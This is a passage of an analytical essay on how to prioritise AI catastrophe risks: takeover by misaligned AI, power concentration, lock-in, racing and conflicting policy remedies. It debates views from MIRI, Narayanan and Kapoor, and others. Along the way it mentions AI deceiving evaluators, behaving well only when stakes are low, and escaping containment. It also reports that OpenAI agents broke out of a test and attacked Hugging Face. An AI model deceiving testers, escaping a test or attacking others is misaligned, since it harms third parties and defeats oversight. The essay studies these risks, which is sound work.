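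One premise is that AI will go far beyond human ability. MIRI points to the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a program can practice Go against itself millions of times, while most real skills require slow and costly experience. Their example is self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On that view, the delay came from AI's inefficient learning from data, which developers can improve.

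The next premise is that such a system would pursue the wrong goals. Developers train AI by rewarding behavior, without choosing what happens inside it. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but left them with a taste for sugar and fat that now leads them to eat junk food. The comparison shows that training can miss its target, but not how often or by how much. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's argument that it is more than 98 percent likely. A review in Lawfare also calls the book's thesis unproven, because nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

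The argument also requires that people get only one attempt. Adler points out in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity could solve alignment by trial and error, as it solved flight, if a failed attempt did not kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that no organization gives an untested system important decisions. If a robot told to fetch paper clips quickly stole them from the shop, people would shut it down long before they let it run a factory. They regard deception during tests as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch it lying. This reply is good for systems that fail openly, but weaker for a system that behaves well only when the stakes are low, since its success in small tasks would be little evidence of how it would behave in large ones.

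Supporters also say that takeover deserves priority because it would end all other options. Charbel-Raphael argues more generally that extinction removes every chance to correct earlier mistakes, while survivors can still solve new problems. But this is equally true of a pandemic that kills everyone, and largely true of a dictatorship that nobody can remove. It is therefore a reason to prioritize permanent catastrophes in general over temporary ones, rather than takeover in particular.

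The last premise is that aligned AI would help with everything else. If superintelligent systems did what people wanted, they could design vaccines, secure computer networks and help governments negotiate. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) quotes a reply from MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, who warn that some challenges will arrive before superintelligence can help and that some solutions need an early start. A group could stage a coup with AI that is good at hacking and planning but far from superintelligent, and the group would then control the better AI that came later.

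These last two premises matter more when the estimated risk of takeover is lower. Someone who accepts MIRI's estimate of 90 percent hardly needs them, because removing any other danger would achieve little while that risk remained. But they are the easiest premises to dispute, and anyone who puts the risk at 5 percent needs both.

### The case for power concentration

At the end of his paper on polycrisis, Bales conjectures that if the danger proves serious enough to act on, people might do well to focus on preventing power concentration, because it plays a central part in all three of his routes to catastrophe. Power concentration can be a catastrophe in itself, and it makes a gradual loss of control worse because fewer people benefit from what the AI systems do. It also makes takeover easier. An AI that already held power on someone's behalf would need less ability to seize control. The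 attempt would also be less risky, so even a system only mildly inclined to seek power might try.

The conjecture depends on Bales's starting assumption that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions. If a single system could overpower many independent governments, spreading power among them would not stop it.

A factor can also appear on every route without being the best one to remove. Suppose permanent power concentration has a 3 percent chance and takeover a separate 6 percent chance. If keeping power dispersed would prevent all of the concentration and a sixth of the takeovers, it would cut the total risk by 4 percentage points, while preventing takeover directly would cut it by 6.

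Another argument for putting power concentration first is that alignment alone doesn't protect most people. *Alignment is not all you need* describes a scenario in which researchers have solved alignment, prevented malfunctions and common forms of misuse, and persuaded the whole world to use only AI that follows its operators' intentions. Whoever controls the systems would still control the world's productive capacity, and might no longer need most people's work.

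People who worry more about AI takeover reply that a would-be ruler has to solve alignment first. A ruler who orders an AI to make the country rich has not specified whether it may poison rivers or how it should treat people who object. A superintelligent system that followed such an order badly could destroy the ruler along with everyone else. If alignment is as hard as MIRI thinks, most attempts to rule the world with superintelligence would end in AI takeover.

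This reply is strong against plans that depend on superintelligence, but a ruler may not need superintelligence. Automated surveillance and armed drones require much less capable AI, which is easier to control. Power concentration could therefore happen before AI takeover, even if takeover would be the more likely result of building superintelligence.

The case also requires the concentration of power to last. *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few* argues that a permanent ruler might stop improving morally. People often change their views because of hardship or unexpected events, and someone who was always safe and comfortable would experience little of either. The ruler would have to seek out uncomfortable ideas deliberately, and the wish to do so would compete with many others. But the concentration would end if the ruler lost interest in power or shared it even once.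 Complacency makes moral progress less likely but doesn't make the regime permanent, so the argument still needs one of the mechanisms that could keep a regime in place.

### The case for lock-in

If civilization lasts a million years, a 50-year dictatorship would take up 0.005 percent of that time, while one that never ends could take up nearly all of it. MacAskill's work on the long-term future suggests that people should concentrate on whatever might become permanent. Bales reasons similarly that power concentration could destroy humanity's potential if it persists.

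This case assumes that the long-term future matters more than anything that happens this century. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some people consider extinction almost infinitely bad because of all the lives that would never exist, and others do not. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government could avoid the dispute by acting only against permanent harms that would also be terrible for people now alive, such as extinction or dictatorship. That would leave out the milder kinds of lock-in, which are the ones other pathways miss.

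The lock-in case also assumes that temporary harms have no lasting effects. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's view that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history", but if risks accumulate as she describes, reversible harms can help cause a permanent collapse. Defenders of the lock-in case can accept this and weight such harms by how much they contribute to a permanent loss, but nobody can measure that contribution well.

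If both assumptions hold, the argument supports prioritizing the pathways that contribute most to permanent loss, even if others are more probable. It doesn't make lock-in an alternative to takeover or war, since either of those might become permanent.

Considering lock-in leads to some work that the other pathways would not. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes among its "grand challenges" the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space that AI makes valuable. Early decisions about either could last a very long time, and could be made without a takeover, a coup or a war.

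### The case for racing and incentives

A race to develop AI makes several pathways more likely, so slowing it could be the most efficient first step. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez in a September 2025 interview that competition between the United States and China dangerously speeds up a path that could end in takeover by misaligned AI. Rendall and colleagues list war as another danger of this race.

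The weakest part of this case is the claim that races contribute to every pathway. MIRI expects current methods to produce a superintelligence with the wrong goals no matter who uses them, so even a careful company with no rivals might lose control. Governments could also cooperate in good faith on an agreement that makes mistaken values permanent. Ending every race would leave both dangers in place, though it would probably give researchers more time to work on them.

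The case also requires that people can prevent or slow the race. Rendall and colleagues think this is still possible because China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They want the United States to improve safety at home, cooperate with China where it can, and avoid provoking a race. By contrast, a US congressional advisory commission on China recommended in 2024 that the government start a program like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence first.

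Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI races are so unusual. Steamboat companies, meatpackers and airlines once neglected safety to compete, because much of the harm fell on other people. Regulators ended those races by making companies bear the costs. Safety can even help a company win. Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo in self-driving cars partly because it lost its license, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after a poor safety record. Countries, which had an arms race in nuclear weapons but not in nuclear power, also have little reason to race toward unsafe uses of AI, because the accidents would mostly hurt their own people.

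Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI and attacks on other countries from this argument, so it does not address Rendall and colleagues' worry about war. Accidents may also spread beyond where they start. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

Finally, supporters assume that acting upstream is more effective than working on each pathway. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone use the avalanche analogy to suggest why it might be. When many hikers could set off a slide, moving the trail may be easier than stopping each of them. But moving a trail is much easier than changing how two great powers treat each other. A modest safeguard that one company can adopt this year might reduce the risk more than a small improvement in the chance of a treaty. Racing has the best claim to be central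 in the upstream sense, but whether working on it is also the best use of effort depends on whether anyone has a workable way to slow it.

### Dividing effort between two risks

Even if everyone agreed on which risk was largest, some effort might still be better spent on others. Suppose two risks that never occur together have probabilities of 8 and 2 percent, and that s units of effort reduce a risk's probability from p to p/(1 + s). The first unit spent on a risk halves its probability, and each further unit reduces it by less.

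| Units on the 8% risk | Units on the 2% risk | Total risk left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 0 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 2 | 3.3% |

A single unit should go entirely to the larger risk, because it would cut that risk from 8 to 4 percent but the smaller risk by only 1 percentage point. A second unit would bring the larger risk down to 2.7 percent. A third would cut it by just 0.7 points, so the smaller risk is then the better target for a whole unit.

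A little extra effort reduces a risk at the rate p/(1 + s)², where p is the initial risk and s is the effort already spent on it. If both risks receive effort, the best division makes these rates equal. With 3 units on the larger risk and 1 on the smaller, the rates are 8/16 and 2/4, which are both 0.5. Ord's rule of dividing resources in proportion to the risks would assign 3.2 and 0.8 units. In this example, that leaves a total risk of 3.02 percent, almost as low as the 3 percent left by the best division.

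A funder who arrives after others have spent 3 units on the larger risk should therefore give the next unit to the smaller one, even though the larger risk was more important to begin with.

The answer also depends on how hard each risk is to reduce. If effort on the larger risk were only a tenth as effective, one unit of effort there would leave a total risk of 9.3 percent, compared with 9 percent if it went to the smaller risk. So researchers who give takeover the same probability can still disagree about where to spend money if they disagree about whether alignment is solvable.

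### The case for pluralism

Pluralists think people should work on several pathways at once, and one of their best reasons is that the estimates are weak. Suppose the analyst in the last example had the two risks the wrong way round. Putting all 4 units of effort into the supposedly larger risk would leave a total risk of 8.4 percent, while putting 3 units into it and 1 into the other would leave 4.5 percent. Spreading the effort gives up some benefit if the estimates are right, but avoids a much worse result if they are wrong. If there were a one-in-four chance that the analyst had swapped the risks, the best division would shift to about 2.5 units for the supposedly larger risk and 1.5 for the other.

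Another reason is that the most important pathway may be one that few people have thought about. In a forum post on structural risks, Justin recalls the economist William Stanley Jevons, who warned in the 19th century that Britain would run out of coal. Because he expected the shortage to stop the country first, Jevons did not explore what another century of burning fossil fuels would do. The problems turned out to include climate change and aggressive states funded by oil. Justin worries that misalignment and misuse are today's equivalent of the coal shortage, since they are among the first dangers anyone would think of.

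The Jevons analogy supports putting some effort into looking for dangers that no list includes, especially as the researchers in the 2020 survey gave "other scenarios" a higher median than any named one. It doesn't show that misalignment is a false alarm, because Jevons was wrong about one resource and plenty of obvious dangers have turned out to be real. Justin suggests copying climate scientists, who project how the causes of harm will develop and then look for what is vulnerable. For AI, this could mean tracking a few abilities that are likely to be both useful and disruptive.

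The usual objection to pluralism is that it spreads effort too thin. The formula p/(1 + s) assumes that every bit of effort helps, with the first bit helping most, but some problems may have a threshold. Suppose the 8 percent risk does not fall until it receives 4 units of effort, and then drops to 1 percent. Putting all 4 units there leaves a total risk of 3 percent, while a 3-and-1 split leaves 9 percent. MIRI's position resembles this, because it thinks only a very forceful policy response would prevent extinction. A half-enforced ban on superintelligence might achieve almost nothing.

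Thresholds don't always favor concentrating resources on one pathway. If work on the larger risk needed 10 units to have any effect and only 4 were available, none should go to it unless the work could attract more support. Anyone who wants all resources devoted to one pathway therefore has to show both that partial efforts fail and that the full effort is feasible.

Attention may be scarcer than money. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* collects complaints that talk of extinction crowds out everything else. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called constant debate about a takeover "an absurd use of our time". The researcher Joy Buolamwini said that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and lawmakers' attention. The article concludes that this probably hasn't happened. Attention to one danger can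 also make people more willing to hear about others, so total attention isn't fixed the way a budget is.

Some people who mainly fear extinction talk in public about job losses or bioterrorism, because those subjects sound more respectable. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls this dishonest and likely to backfire, since audiences notice when a speaker's stated concern isn't their main one. The criticism applies to pluralism as a public relations strategy, but not to people who think several pathways matter.

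A field can also be pluralist when each of its members works on only one pathway. A vaccine expert who spent a fifth of the week on each of five pathways would probably do all of them badly. Specialists can each concentrate on one problem while funders and governments make sure that someone is working on every serious pathway.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor question whether governments should plan around catastrophic pathways at all. They expect AI to change society over decades while people and institutions remain in control. If so, the most important dangers are problems such as inequality, job losses, discrimination and the decline of the free press, which they consider extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan concludes that there is work to do on preparing for catastrophes but "we're on track".

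In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They argue that nuclear war is different because more research won't reveal what leaders will decide in ten years.

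The AI Futures Project replies that the distinction is only a matter of degree. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 percent or more. New facts about China's plans for Taiwan, for example, could change those estimates, just as new facts about AI could change forecasts about AI.

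A risk that may be zero can still deserve action. If there is a 75 percent chance that the danger is zero and a 25 percent chance that it is 20 percent, the overall risk is 5 percent. The AI Futures Project recalls early March 2020, when some commentators thought a Covid pandemic was too uncertain to worry about because it required unproven assumptions. Waiting for proof would have meant waiting until the virus was everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to fund research on AI risks, monitor failures and protect whistleblowers.

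Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that nobody has a sound basis for putting probabilities on AI catastrophes, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise models. Instead of relying on cost-benefit calculations, they would choose policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. This is good advice where such policies exist, but policymakers would still have to judge probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend that governments cautiously promote open models, while admitting that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. That recommendation makes sense only if they consider uncontrollable superintelligence fairly unlikely, at least for now.

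The dispute about speed is partly about which users matter. Narayanan and Kapoor say that hospitals and courts adopt new methods slowly because mistakes can have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project answers that the most eager users set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals' involvement. In its scenario, the users who matter most are AI companies, governments and armies, and AI companies have few obstacles to using their own models. Widespread use of AI is still different from institutions handing over decisions to it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

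Slow adoption would not protect against misuse, because an attacker does not need to reorganize a company or wait for regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their optimism about misuse depends on defenders gaining as much from AI as attackers do.

They also expect outside defenses, such as secure networks and close monitoring, to contain a misaligned system. The AI Futures Project agrees that these help while AI is close to human ability, but compares a superintelligent opponent to a foreign intelligence service. Besides using good passwords, spy agencies try to make sure that their own employees aren't working for the enemy. The equivalent for AI is alignment.

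Two kinds of evidence could help decide between these views. The first is whether AI surpasses people in areas where Narayanan and Kapoor think humans are already near the limit. They predicted that it would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* says these predictions are already false or soon will be. The second is where the harm begins. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the risk comes from the use of AI products, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, before any customer was involved. OpenAI then slowed some of its training to improve safety, which fits their view better.

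### When remedies conflict

If the remedies for different pathways never interfered with one another, it would matter less which pathway people called central, because work on one would at worst leave the others unchanged. In practice, some measures move risk from one pathway to another:

| Measure | Could reduce | Could increase |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only one project, or a few, to build the most capable AI | Racing, misuse and careless development | Power concentration |
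| Publish the weights of powerful models | Power concentration | Misuse and loss of control |
| Make AI follow its operators' orders more reliably | Takeover | Misuse and power concentration |
| Strengthen defenses against pathogens and cyberattacks | Misuse and some forms of takeover | Little, apart from the cost |

Centralizing development is the clearest example of a measure that reduces some risks but increases others. A government supervising a single project could let it proceed more slowly, and terrorists would find it harder to obtain the best models. But the people in charge of the project would have no rivals, and if many services relied on its model, one fault could affect them all. Wide release, by contrast, makes it harder for anyone to monopolize AI but removes the developer's ability to stop dangerous uses.

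Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise won't resolve this disagreement, because each side's remedy makes the other side's problem worse. They favor resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm wherever it comes from. Toner also favors it in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI might help someone cause mass deaths, but thinks a strict regime to keep powerful models out of most people's hands would fail and damage freedom.

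The 2026 follow-up explains why restricting AI might fail. Limiting nuclear weapons has taken treaties, inspections and even military force, and it works as well as it does partly because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. They expect rivals to match the best models within months, so governments would have to keep adding restrictions, perhaps on published research and on where researchers may move. They note that the US government once tried to restrict encryption because criminals might use it, but later dropped most of those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

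The encryption case doesn't reflect that releasing a model can be harder to undo than restricting it. A government can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to promote open models and be ready to change course is therefore safer for models whose dangers people already understand. But restrictions can also become permanent if those who benefit from them gain enough power to keep them.

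Timing can reduce the conflict. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limits on access may help in the short run. Suppose open models will match a new system's hacking ability in six months. If hospitals and power companies can fix their software in four months, temporarily restricting access to the new system gives them enough time without creating a lasting monopoly. If they need two years, the restriction covers only a quarter of that time, and the government should spend more on speeding up the repairs.

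Governments could also centralize development without centralizing control. Several of them could jointly supervise one project, with independent auditors and a rule that no single official may give its AI important orders. That would keep some of the safety benefits of a single project while making a coup harder. The country hosting the computers could still use its soldiers to seize them. The partners could reduce that danger by dividing the computers among several countries, so that none could run the system alone.
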